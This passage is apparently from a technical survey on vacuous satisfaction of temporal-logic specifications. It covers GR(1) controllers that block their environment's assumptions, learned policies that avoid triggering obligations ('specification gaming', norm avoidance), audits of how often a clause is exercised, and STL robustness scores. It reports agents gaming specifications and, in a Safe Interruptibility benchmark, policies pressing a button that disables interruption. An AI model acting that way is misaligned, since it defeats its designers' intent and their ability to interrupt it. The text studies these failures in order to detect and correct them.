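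Majumdar and colleagues found the same behaviour in a maze of three columns and two rows. The robot and an obstacle each have to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, and both must cross the middle column. The standard algorithm, run in the tool slugs, produced a controller that makes the robot wait for the obstacle to move up, drive into the obstacle's lower goal cell and stay there forever. They enlarged the maze in several ways, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for all five sizes they report.

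These mazes were designed to show the problem, so they can't indicate how often it occurs elsewhere. Maoz and Ringert (2016) analysed a broader set of 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and concluded that specifications commonly allow a controller to win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Even when a specification allows this, whether a tool returns such a controller depends on which moves it finds first.

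### When a broken assumption is a fair excuse

The designer asked for deliveries only if the door keeps opening, and the door did not open. Some failed assumptions reasonably excuse the parked robot for not delivering, depending on what the robot could have done about them.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) illustrates this with a service contract. An IT provider promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, it will either deliver a new one or send a technician, who will repair the computer and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockage eventually clears, but the provider can also block the road itself. If it blocks the road forever and does no repairs, it satisfies the contract by making the assumption false. It also satisfies the contract if it leaves the road alone and sends the technician, and then the assumption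 can still hold. If it always delivers a new computer, it keeps its promise regardless of traffic.

The provider can prevent the road from clearing but cannot guarantee that it clears. Similarly, the robot can keep the door from opening but cannot guarantee that it opens. Other assumptions, such as "the building has electricity", may be outside a robot's influence, and if one of those fails, the robot has a fair excuse for missing its deliveries. When the robot can make an assumption false, the excuse is fair only if the environment could still have satisfied the assumption given how the robot behaved. The robot therefore has a fair excuse if the door stays shut while it waits one step back, but not if it parks where the sensor prevents the door from opening.

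Even when an assumption fails through no fault of the robot, it isn't sensible for the robot to stop working. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* accepts "assumptions imply guarantees" as a natural definition of correctness but calls it a very incomplete description of what is desirable. One of the paper's further goals, "Don't be Lazy!", is that a system should fulfil its guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. For example, a delivery robot behind a jammed door could still serve the rooms on its own side.

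*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (2024) applies a similar idea at runtime to recover from violated assumptions, including when the system itself was uncooperative. In its example, the desired repair is a new skill that takes the robot through a walkway instead of an aisle.

### Repairing the specification

The most direct remedy is to write a well-separated specification, in which the environment can always meet its assumptions whatever the system does. Klein and Pnueli introduced this idea in work on GR(1) synthesis. An engineer can test for it by replacing the guarantees with "false" and using the synthesis tool to look for a controller, both from the start and from positions that a run can reach later. Any controller the tool returns must succeed by making the assumptions false.

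Maoz and Ringert compute strategies that show how a system can force the environment to violate the assumptions. They also find a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. In the doorway example, the core contains both assumptions, because the environment could satisfy assumption 1 alone by opening the door, or assumption 2 alone by never moving it.

One repair is to change assumption 1 to GF(open ∨ at_door), which lets the door stay closed while the robot stands beside it. The parked robot now makes the assumption true, so it must make deliveries to win, and it loses because it makes none. The robot that steps back still wins, because after it leaves the door area, only an open door can satisfy the assumption.

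A well-separated specification works with any GR(1) tool without changes to the algorithm, but the engineer has to find and correct each loophole. Ehlers and colleagues argue that adding exceptions for every case would defeat the purpose of synthesis, because such cases can be numerous and hard to find. Cores make loopholes easier to find, but the engineer still has to decide what the environment can be expected to do.

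### Changing the synthesis algorithm

Ehlers and colleagues instead keep the specification and change what counts as an acceptable controller. Their cooperative controllers satisfy the original formula and also ensure that every point in every run has a possible continuation in which all the assumptions hold, and therefore the guarantees too. So a robot may block a door or trap an obstacle for a while, but not permanently.

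To find controllers that keep the environment's goals reachable, one method first deletes every robot move that would leave the environment without a legal reply. It then adds two conditions to the standard calculation. Each waiting zone must contain a path that leads towards the robot's goal, and every environment goal must be reachable from each winning position without leaving the winning positions. The resulting controller cycles through the environment's goals as well as the robot's, giving the environment a chance to reach each of its own.

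Majumdar and colleagues use almost the same requirement, which they call non-conflictingness. After every finite beginning of a run, the environment must still be able to meet its recurring goals. They prove that their algorithm keeps the quadratic bound of standard GR(1) synthesis on the number of symbolic steps, which are operations on whole sets of states.

They also show that no temporal-logic formula about single runs can express this requirement. If the door stays shut throughout a run, the robot may have blocked it, or the environment may have left it shut when it could have opened it. The run's labels may not be enough to tell which happened. That requires looking at the controller's other possible runs, so a designer can't solve the problem by adding another GR(1) clause.

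The table compares the reported computation times, including the time to extract a strategy where the researchers measured it separately.

| Task | Standard algorithm | Algorithm that rules out permanent blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 8 grid, Ehlers and colleagues | 0.8 s | 1.3 s |
| 32 × 32 maze with a door, Ehlers and colleagues | 27.7 s | 464.1 s |
| 3 × 20 maze, Majumdar and colleagues | 21 s | 201 s |
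| The same 3 × 20 maze with an obstacle that the robot cannot block, Majumdar and colleagues | 37 s | 163 s |

The third row partly compares times for different results. The standard algorithm took 21 seconds to find a 64-state strategy that blocks the obstacle, while the new one found a 5,799-state strategy that visits all the goals. In the last row, the obstacle can jump over the robot, so both algorithms must find a strategy that does the task. The new algorithm then takes about four times as long as the standard one, rather than almost ten. But in a maze with 63 columns and two rows, the gap was large even when blocking was impossible, with the standard algorithm taking 2 seconds and the new one 54.

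These methods guarantee that the environment has a way to satisfy its assumptions, but a real environment may be unable to use it. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, an obstacle must return to its lower corner to recharge before it can continue to the upper one. The robot blocks the way back to the lower corner but leaves the upper corner reachable. The obstacle still has a route on the map that would meet its goals, but it can't complete that route without recharging.

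A cooperative controller may not exist, for instance if the environment can always reach a position where it has no legal move. In such cases, Ehlers and colleagues suggest starting with a standard controller and switching to a cooperative one as soon as the run reaches a position from which one exists.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* extends this approach to full LTL and to several levels of cooperation. Each level combines what a system can enforce with what it can keep possible, and 14 levels remain after equivalent and trivial ones are removed. The algorithm selects the highest achievable level and moves to a better one if the environment's behaviour later allows it. Some levels have no natural order, so a designer may have to choose between a robot that always completes its task but obstructs people and one that leaves people free but completes the task only if they behave as assumed.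 The procedure takes doubly exponential time, which Ehlers and colleagues consider unsuitable for robotics, so they developed the GR(1) version.

*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents a way to synthesize controllers that never prevent an environment assumption from being satisfied, even when the specification would allow it. The paper also gives faster checks for specifications that are not well separated, so an engineer can find out whether a specification lets the controller block its assumptions and also get a controller that doesn't.

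### Requiring a run in which the guarantees matter

Another remedy comes from vacuity detection. *Vacuity in synthesis* (2021) extends the synthesis tool PARTY to combine formulas that must hold in every run with formulas that must hold in at least one. For the doorway, every run would have to satisfy "assumptions imply guarantees", and at least one run would have to satisfy the assumptions. The parked robot fails the second requirement. A controller that meets both must have at least one run in which the door keeps opening and the robot keeps delivering.

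Requiring only one such run is a weak condition. A controller could move away from the door for one step, make deliveries forever if the door opens at once, and otherwise return and block the door forever. Bloem and colleagues leave "some run is good" out of their main hierarchy because it lets the system behave arbitrarily once the environment departs from that run. The cooperative controllers described above cannot block the door forever after a delay, because they must keep a good continuation available at every step.

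A designer can ask for more witnesses, but there may be no natural place to stop. *Vacuity in synthesis* gives specifications that lead to infinite chains of increasingly interesting systems, so the designer has to decide how much variety is enough.

### Specifications with idle parts

Some specifications contain a part that does no work in any system. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call a formula inherently vacuous if replacing one of its subformulas with arbitrary truth values gives an equivalent formula. In robot terms, one of their examples becomes

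G(carrying → F docked) ∧ G(¬carrying → F docked)

The robot must eventually dock if it is carrying something, and also if it isn't. The formula is therefore equivalent to GF docked, and "carrying" has no effect on whether it is satisfied. Fisman and colleagues prove that a formula is inherently vacuous in this sense exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Their systems can have many possible runs, and the result doesn't hold for systems restricted to a single run.

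They also define a version for synthesis, in which a formula counts as vacuous if a stronger version is still achievable, even if the two are not equivalent. The original doorway specification is vacuous in this sense because replacing its guarantee with "false" leaves a formula that the parked robot can satisfy. The two formulas are not equivalent, since the robot that makes deliveries satisfies only the original. A synthesis tool may therefore return a controller that satisfies the specification vacuously or one that does not.

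Checking a formula for inherent vacuity takes polynomial space if the check only tests whether the formula is equivalent to its stronger version over all traces. For systems that respond to inputs, the check takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as deciding whether any controller exists. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a real hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant. Redundancy can therefore be extensive in practice, but one set of formulas is not enough to estimate how common it is. They note that different people often write different parts of a specification without noticing how the parts interact.

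Researchers have since adapted inherent vacuity to GR(1). Their checks detect idle elements, such as an assumption or guarantee that adds nothing, and idle values that a variable can never take. The researchers reduce these checks to LTL satisfiability, deciding whether any trace makes a formula true. They also introduce a vacuity core to locate the cause. For example, in a patrol specification with the guarantees GF a, GF b and GF(a ∨ b), the third guarantee is idle. GF a alone makes it redundant, so GF a can serve as the core.

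Their evaluation on benchmarks from the literature found that vacuities are common in GR(1) specifications and that removing idle elements can significantly reduce synthesis time. The complexity bound that Majumdar and colleagues prove for their algorithm may explain the reduction. The bound grows with the number of robot goals multiplied by the number of environment goals, so deleting one of three patrol goals cuts it by a third.

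Removing redundant elements won't stop a robot from blocking a door. In the doorway example, neither assumption follows from the other, and the useful controller needs both. An engineer who checks only for redundancy would therefore find nothing to remove, and the synthesis tool could still return the controller that parks the robot in the doorway.

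## Learned policies that never trigger a clause

The controller that parks in the doorway comes from an algorithm with a full model of the game. A reinforcement learner has no such model and learns by trial and error. It can still end up avoiding its obligations, because the acceptance reward is the same whether the robot met an obligation or never incurred one.

### Why the detour earns more

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two routes. The detour has no spills, and the robot delivers the parcel there without a collision with probability 0.95. The corridor has the same probability of collision-free delivery but always contains a spill, which the robot manages to clean up 90% of the time. A run through the corridor therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the acceptance reward is 1, these probabilities are also the expected rewards, so the optimal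 policy takes the detour and never cleans up a spill.

More generally, the corridor is better only if its probability of a safe delivery, multiplied by the probability of a successful clean-up, exceeds the detour's probability of a safe delivery. If the detour succeeded only 80% of the time, the robot would do better to use the corridor and clean. When the routes are equally safe, any chance of a failed clean-up favours the detour. If they are equally safe and cleaning always works, the routes tie and the reward does not determine which one the robot learns.

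The incentive to take the detour is stronger early in training. A robot that has not yet learned to clean might succeed by luck 10% of the time, so the corridor's value is 0.095, a tenth of the detour's. If the learner then settles on the detour, it rarely practises cleaning, so its estimate of the corridor's value can stay low even if practice would have made cleaning reliable.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, call it "specification gaming" when a learning agent satisfies the literal specification but not the intended one. They think this behaviour cannot be eliminated beforehand, but note that detecting it can point to constraints the designer left out. In the detour example, the missing constraint might be that the robot should keep the corridor clean.

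### When avoidance is what the designer wanted

Some triggers are events that nobody wants. For a robot carrying an open bucket, the best way to satisfy G(spill → F clean) is to avoid spilling. An inspection robot can also satisfy G(inspection_started → F inspection_finished) by never starting an inspection, but then it fails to do its job. The two clauses have the same logical form, so a designer needs to know what the trigger means to tell whether avoiding it is good.

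*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives an example where avoiding the trigger looks right. A drone in a small gridworld carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and it may fly over a playground only if it visits a checkpoint that inspects the cargo. The drone can satisfy this rule by avoiding the playground, with an expected utility just below 120, or by visiting the checkpoint, with an expected utility below 40, so the policy search keeps the policy that avoids the playground.

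The size of that gap depends on the drone's policy using only its current position, so the drone cannot change its route after visiting the checkpoint. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that if it could, it would take the shorter northern route from there, and visiting the checkpoint would be the better option. A policy that also takes an automaton state as input can remember the visit. A designer who finds that a robot avoids a trigger should therefore check whether its policy can represent the alternative.

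The drone's rule also has a probability in its antecedent, requiring the checkpoint only if the drone reaches the playground with probability at least 0.75. Under a literal reading, a policy that flies over the playground on 70% of its trips never triggers this requirement. The search kept a much stricter policy, which avoids the playground with a probability of about 0.75, but the formula did not require this.

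A robot can also escape a rule by making one of its exceptions apply. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In one example, a tram has to respect the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which increases its reward, and then speeds legally because it is late. If the rule is written as G(on_schedule → ¬speeding), it still holds because the tram made the antecedent false. In another example, a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, the player may not eat ghosts except in self-defence next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the player has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

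Alcaraz judges such cases by who made the rule inapplicable and why. An agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. If something else, such as an obstacle blocking the road, caused the exception, the agent may use it, but should still prefer a route that follows the rule if there is one. The agent may also create an exception as a side effect of pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a household that gives some of its energy to its neighbours may then qualify to buy more from the grid.

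To train agents that respect these distinctions, Alcaraz ranks objectives instead of adding them into one reward. The agent first minimises outright violations, then breaches of rules that it made inapplicable itself. After that it tries to reach its goals, then to follow even the rules that no longer apply, and finally to collect reward. An extra condition covers the household that shares its energy. The policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of six test cases, while the complete method did so in all six. The cases are tiny deterministic worlds, and Alcaraz's definition determines which behaviour is correct, so the result shows that the method implements the definition. It gives little evidence of how the method would perform on a larger task.

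### Why requiring a spill rewards the robot for causing one

A designer who wants the robot to clean might add F spill to the delivery formula, so that a run without a spill no longer counts as a success. The detour then earns no reward. Suppose spills appear in the corridor by themselves in 20% of episodes, and the robot can also cause one by knocking over a bucket. If it waits for spills, it satisfies the new formula with probability 0.2 × 0.855 = 0.171. If it knocks over the bucket every time and then cleans up, the probability is 0.855, so its expected acceptance reward is five times as high.

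If the robot has no way to cause spills, the added clause makes it fail in the 80% of episodes in which nobody spills anything, so its satisfaction probability cannot exceed 0.2. The learner also receives a reward much less often, which slows training. Prohibiting the robot from causing spills removes the incentive to tip the bucket, but it requires a proposition that records who caused each spill. Even with this prohibition, the robot would gain by waiting where spills are common instead of delivering its parcel.

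Adding a formula that requires the trigger works better when the trigger is part of the robot's job. Adding F inspection_started gives the inspection robot a reason to start, as the designer wanted, and the original clause then requires it to finish. When the trigger is an accident, a person in danger or an equipment failure, the designer needs a way to test the response without rewarding the event.

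### Measuring how often a clause mattered

Bacchiani's preprint proposes an audit that measures the role of a clause in a learned policy's successes. It applies the mutation test for vacuity to each successful trace and counts a part of the formula as exercised if the trace fails the strengthened formula. The policy's conditional vacuity is

V = 1 − Pr(clause exercised | formula satisfied)

If a robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 episodes and has to clean a spill in 95 of those successes, V for "clean" is 1 − 95/950 = 0.9. V is undefined for a policy that never succeeds. Bacchiani also excludes parts that every successful trace needs, such as "delivered" in F delivered, because their V is always 0.

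Counting only successes can hide how often the robot meets a spill. Suppose the robot chooses the corridor half the time but cleans only 10% of the spills. Detour runs contribute 0.475 to its satisfaction probability and corridor runs contribute 0.0475, so V is about 0.91. A reader might conclude that the robot nearly always avoids spills, when it meets one in half of its episodes and usually fails to clean it. Reporting how often the trigger occurred across all episodes, including failures, would distinguish a robot that avoids spills from one that meets them and fails to clean them.

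A high V may also be unavoidable. To check this, the audit calculates an environmental floor, the lowest V that any policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability η. In the two-route example, only the detour succeeds 95% of the time, so at η = 0.95 the floor is 1. At η = 0.85 the robot can always use the corridor, and the floor is 0. At η = 0.9 the robot can take the corridor in at most about 53% of episodes and the detour in the rest. Half of its successes then involve cleaning, so the floor is 0.5. The designer can therefore also use the floor to see how much reliability the robot would have to give up to trigger the clause.

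For small environments, a computer can find the floor exactly. One method guesses a value v and asks whether some policy has a satisfaction probability of at least η and a V of at most v. The condition on V is equivalent to

Pr(satisfied and exercised) ≥ (1 − v) · Pr(satisfied)

Both probabilities are linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, so the method can answer the question with a linear program. It then halves the range of possible values and repeats.

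The audit's remaining measure, matched-reference excess, is a learned policy's V minus the average V of other learned policies that perform about equally well. Policies match if their satisfaction probabilities are within 0.02 of each other and their task returns differ by at most 5% of the range of possible returns. A positive excess means that the policy exercises the clause less than the matched policies do on average.

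### Two routes across a frozen lake

FrozenLake is a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani labels two of its cells "act" and "reset" and uses the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and later through "reset", and the other avoids "act". Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act. The route that avoids "act" still satisfies the changed formula, so its V is 1. The other route does not, so its V is 0. Both routes satisfy the original formula with probability 1 and have the same task return. The floor is 0 because a fully successful route exercises the clause.

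In this version of FrozenLake, every move has the intended effect, so nothing corresponds to the clean-up that fails 10% of the time. Both routes are also optimal. The experiment therefore tests which of several equally good routes a learner settles on, not whether robots respond to the incentive in the delivery example.

Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards: the acceptance reward, the shaped reward based on distance from acceptance, and the environment's task reward, which ignores the formula. All the learners used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state and time step and updates it after each move.

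| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoided "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |
| Task | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |

The preprint reports the means, the intervals and that 44 of the 50 acceptance-reward policies had a positive excess. The counts in the last column are calculated from those figures. On a deterministic map, a policy that always takes its preferred action follows a single path, so its V is either 0 or 1. If all the satisfying policies perform equally well, only these counts reproduce the three means. One task-reward policy did not satisfy the formula, so its V is undefined.

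The counts are easier to interpret than the means. Excess is relative, so a negative value does not imply that a policy usually exercised the clause. Nearly half of the policies trained with the shaped reward avoided "act". That share differs from the share for the task reward by nine percentage points, which is less than one standard error at this sample size. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the shaped reward encourages the agent to exercise the clause more than the task reward does, even though the task reward ignores the formula. By contrast, 88% of the policies trained with the acceptance reward avoided the trigger.

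One possible explanation for these results is that a route through "act" gives an exploring agent one more way to fail, because the agent must then visit "reset" and random moves may take it elsewhere. Its first successes under the acceptance reward are therefore more likely to come from routes that avoid "act". Once the agent has learned to value such a route, it gains nothing by switching to an equally good one. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and smaller, with different learning and exploration settings, and with another learning algorithm, SARSA. These reruns reduce the risk that the result depends on one configuration, but they all use the same map and clause.

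A policy that triggers a clause is also only weak evidence that the clause affected training. Of the 49 task-reward policies that satisfied the formula, 21 passed through "act" and then "reset", although their reward referred to neither cell. Likewise, the clause about spills may have had no effect on how a robot learned, even if the robot cleans up every spill on its route.

### Taxi and the other benchmarks

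In Taxi, another standard gridworld, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani adds a clause that requires the agent to visit a maintenance location after a maintenance warning. The learners had 22 steps per episode and five runs for each reward. Every policy completed the ride and avoided the warning, so V for the maintenance visit was 1 throughout. The type of reward made no difference, unlike in FrozenLake.

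Bacchiani concludes from this uniform result that the environment determined the clause's role. That would be certain if the floor were also 1, meaning that no equally successful policy could trigger the warning and then visit the location. Fifteen policies that make the same choice do not show that the floor is 1, because the learners could all prefer the same route for other reasons.

The remaining benchmarks produced several other patterns.

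| Benchmark | Clause or choice under audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld | Collect coffee first or mail first | All policies succeeded. Each order was irrelevant in about half of them, with no clear difference between rewards |
| Water tank | Stay in a valve mode for a while after switching | The tank's dynamics forced switching, so V was 0 for both formula-based rewards |
| 9 × 9 colour grid | Avoid bomb contact after a dangerous streak | 28 of 28 learners with the shaped reward found a satisfying policy, against 0 of 28 with each of the others |
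| Safe Interruptibility | Never press a button that disables interruption | 47 of 50 task-reward policies pressed it, and none of the others did |

In the colour grid, V is undefined for the learners that failed, so it makes no sense to ask whether they avoided the trigger until they can do the task. The shaped reward had a clear advantage here because it made the task learnable. In Safe Interruptibility, the task reward favours pressing the button, so the designer must resolve that conflict between objectives before comparing V. A single satisfaction probability would not distinguish these problems from a robot avoiding a trigger.

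### Why weakening a clause and retraining may show nothing

To find out whether a clause influenced training, a researcher might remove or weaken it, train again and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this experiment can be uninformative. If every trace that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, then any policy that satisfies the original with probability 1 is optimal for both formulas, under the acceptance reward and under the shaped reward.

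Let π be a policy that satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. Every trace that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one, so π satisfies the weak formula with probability 1 too. If the acceptance reward is R, a policy's expected reward is R times its satisfaction probability, which is at most R. The expected reward of π is R under both formulas, so π is optimal for both. The shaped reward's intermediate terms cancel over an episode, so it has the same optimal policies as the acceptance reward, and π is optimal for both formulas under the shaped reward as well.

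Suppose the robot can clean perfectly and both of its routes, the corridor and the detour, are safe. Both routes are then optimal with or without the cleaning clause. If the robot switches routes after retraining, the change may reflect only how the learner broke a tie. Nor does keeping the same route show that the clause had no influence.

When no policy is perfect, the clause can change which policies are optimal. In the earlier example, both routes succeed 95% of the time without the clause. With it, the corridor's success rate falls to 85.5%, leaving the detour as the only optimal route. A learner could still choose the detour in both cases, because it is optimal with or without the clause.

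Many weakened formulas fail for simpler reasons. In the delivery formula, weakening "spill" replaces it with "false", and weakening "clean" replaces it with "true". Either change makes the cleaning clause true in every run, so both produce the same formula, and retraining cannot show which part mattered. Bacchiani calls this a collision. A weakened formula may also simplify to a constant, or differ from the original only on traces that the environment cannot produce.

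Bacchiani looked for such problems in 173 published specifications. Of these, 149 came from DeepLTL, a method for training agents on many LTL tasks, and 24 from work on reward machines. The specifications contain 4,526 occurrences of subformulas, of which only 631, or 14%, passed the syntactic screen. The screen flagged 3,482 occurrences for collisions and 1,297 because satisfaction always requires them; some were flagged for both reasons. The default weakening therefore seldom gives a usable retraining experiment in these specifications. The study involved no learner, so it does not estimate how often robots avoid triggers.

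Bacchiani then tested whether a better experiment could detect an effect of training. In FrozenLake, one group of 50 learners had to visit "act" and another 50 had to avoid it. Neither objective implies the other, so the theorem does not apply, and both allow the same task return. Every learner satisfied its objective. The squared maximum mean discrepancy between the cells the two groups visited was 0.618, compared with a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to random seeds (p = 0.0005). A large difference is unsurprising because the objectives contradict each other. The result confirms that the measurement works, but it does not show that a clause in an ordinary specification typically changes what a robot learns.

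### Tests that force the trigger

If the robot avoids every spill, its ordinary runs provide no evidence about whether it would clean one. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger. For the delivery robot, an engineer could start each test with a spill directly in front of it, or put spills on every route. The engineer can then report the fraction of these tests in which the robot cleans, alongside the ordinary satisfaction probability. A robot with a satisfaction probability of 0.95 might clean 190 of 200 forced spills or only 12, and these results would lead to different decisions about where to use it.

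The engineer also needs to confirm that the test produced the trigger, since a robot may leave the area before its sensors detect the spill. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* provides a check for recorded signals. It turns a request-response requirement into a formula stating that the request never happens. A test run that satisfies this formula does not test the response. Here the engineer would check G ¬spill on each recording and exclude any run that satisfies it from the success rate. Posada-Moreno, Langbort and Trimpe apply a related diagnostic, Rule Status Assessment, to reinforcement learning. It uses LTL rules to describe an agent's behaviour at individual time steps, which a single reward for a whole episode cannot do.

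The designer can also force triggers during training. Suppose 30% of training episodes contain an unavoidable spill and the formula is unchanged. A robot that takes the detour whenever possible and never cleans succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. If it learns to clean 90% of the unavoidable spills, the probability rises to 0.665 + 0.3 × 0.855 = 0.9215. The robot now has a reason to learn to clean, but none to cause spills, because knocking over a bucket would only add a chance of failure. It will still avoid spills when it can, so this method is not enough for a robot whose job is to look for them.

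*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) applies a similar approach to driving agents, with traffic rules written in LTL. An agent first learns regular driving, then continues training in scenarios where it must break a rule to proceed, for example by leaving the road to get around an obstacle. As the agent approaches the obstacle, a module activates a rulebook that greatly reduces the penalty for leaving the road. The designers place the obstacle in the agent's way, so the agent practises the exception without receiving a reward for finding obstacles.

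A related experiment shows the risk of judging a policy only under its training conditions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random gridworlds in which an agent had to avoid coins with a probability above 0.75, although coins increased its reward. During training, a shield blocked any action that would violate this obligation. An agent that updated its policy using only the reward never violated the obligation in training, but without the shield its average probability of satisfying the obligation was below 0.2. The shield had kept the agent away from coins, but the agent had not learned to avoid them. Similarly, the delivery robot may clean poorly even if it has a perfect record on routes without spills.

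Forced tests can be misleading if the situations are unrealistic. A robot that starts surrounded by spills may fail in ways it never would on a normal day, and it may not recognise coloured paper as a spill. The success rate also depends on which spills the engineer chose. If those spills differ from the ones in the building, the rate should not simply replace the cleaning probability in a calculation such as 0.95 × 0.9.

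### Evidence from larger systems

The measurements of trigger avoidance described here come from gridworlds and other small finite models. In Bacchiani's single-author preprint, the evidence that reward type affects avoidance comes from one clause in FrozenLake. Bacchiani also wrote the audit formulas for the standard benchmarks, including the FrozenLake clause about "act" and "reset". Several other benchmarks keep their published maps, rewards and dynamics, so it is less likely that the environments were tuned to produce the results.

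Alcaraz provides some independent support, having noticed norm avoidance while evaluating an architecture in which a system of advisors supervises a learning agent. Those experiments also used small environments, including variants of Taxi. The traffic-rule study uses deep reinforcement learning, including Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network algorithm, but it addresses how to train agents for a trigger, not how often they would avoid one. It is therefore still unknown how common trigger avoidance is among deep-learned policies or physical robots.

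Part of the audit would transfer easily to such robots. A monitor can check each recorded trace exactly, so an evaluator can estimate V from a sample of runs. If a robot succeeds in 300 independent episodes and never exercises the cleaning clause, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it exercises the clause in fewer than 1% of its successes. Bacchiani expects the floor and the matched comparisons to be harder, because they would need approximate optimisation and a way to decide which complex policies count as similar. An evaluator who cannot calculate the floor for a physical robot can still put a spill on the only available route and record what the robot does.

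## Robustness scores that reward staying away from the antecedent

An acceptance reward is the same for a robot that avoids spills as for one that cleans them up. A robustness reward also depends on the margin of satisfaction, so a robot that keeps far away from a trigger can score much higher than one that meets the trigger and responds correctly.

### How signal temporal logic produces a score

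Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 for real-valued signals, such as a distance or a speed. Its basic statements, called predicates, compare a signal with a threshold. Its temporal operators can have time windows. F[0,20] clean means that the robot cleans within the next 20 seconds, and G[5,10] p means that p is true at every moment from 5 to 10 seconds from now.

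A formula's robustness ρ comes from the margins of its predicates. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the standard rules:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f at time t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
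| F[a,b] φ | the highest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |

A positive result means that the formula is true, and a negative one that it is false. Implication has no rule of its own. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), like most work on STL, defines a → b as ¬a ∨ b, so its standard robustness is

max(−ρ(a), ρ(b))

The first term measures how far the trigger is from happening, and the second measures how well the robot responds.

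### Slowing down near an obstacle

Suppose a robot has to stay below 0.5 m/s whenever an obstacle is within 2 m. The score at each moment is max(distance − 2, 0.5 − speed), and the score for a run is the lowest of these values.

A robot that stays 10 m from every obstacle and drives at 3 m/s scores max(8, −2.5) = 8. Another robot comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle but has already slowed to 0.3 m/s, so it scores max(−0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. Both runs satisfy the rule, but the first scores 40 times as much. The best response, a complete stop, would raise the second robot's score only to 0.5, the same as it would get for driving past the obstacle at 3 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m.

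The score also gives a learner poor guidance. A robot that is 1.5 m from an obstacle and moving at 3 m/s scores −0.5. If it brakes to 1 m/s, it still scores −0.5, because the distance term is larger than the speed term. Moving even a centimetre away raises the score. An optimiser that follows small improvements will tend to keep the robot away from obstacles and may never learn that braking helps.

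Other clauses can limit this effect. Suppose the robot must also get within 0.3 m of a delivery point, which adds a term of at most 0.3. "And" takes the minimum of its terms, so the distant run now scores at most 0.3 and the slow one 0.2. The distant run still scores higher, but by much less. If the only route to the delivery point passes the obstacle, a robot that stays away fails to deliver and its score becomes negative.

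When outcomes are random, a large margin can outweigh a lower probability of success in the average score. A route that scores 8 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest averages 7.1, more than a route that always scores 0.2. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own robustness-based reward. It proves that a policy's satisfaction probability is at least its expected score divided by the highest possible score, because violating runs contribute at most zero to the expected score. But if the highest possible score is 8, the bound guarantees only a 2.5% satisfaction probability for a policy that always scores 0.2, even though that policy never violates the formula.

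### Comparing metres with metres per second

The implication takes the larger of a distance and a speed, so the score depends on the units. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the distant robot scores 800. In kilometres it scores 0.008, less than the 0.2 of a robot that drives past the obstacle at a steady 0.3 m/s. Changing the unit therefore reverses which behaviour the optimiser ranks higher, even though the rule and the behaviours are the same.

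*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem. It particularly affects formulas that require an event to trigger a countermeasure, and many industrial specifications have this form.

Designers can remove the dependence on units by dividing each margin by the signal's range. With a range of 10 m for distance and 3 m/s for speed, the original distant run scores 0.8 and the original slow run scores about 0.07. The distant run still scores higher because its distance margin is a much larger fraction of the signal's range than the slow run's speed margin is.

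### Errors in the formula and gaps in the recordings

A high score can hide a misspecified formula as well as a run that avoided the trigger. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, check for both. They first check the formula without a system, in three steps. A validity check finds formulas that are always true or always false, a redundancy check looks for conjuncts that follow from the others, and a vacuity check applies the mutation test to what remains.

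One of their examples shows why the first step is needed. A person with a background in formal logic had to express that a car's speed will go over 100 within the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. The answer was

F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100)

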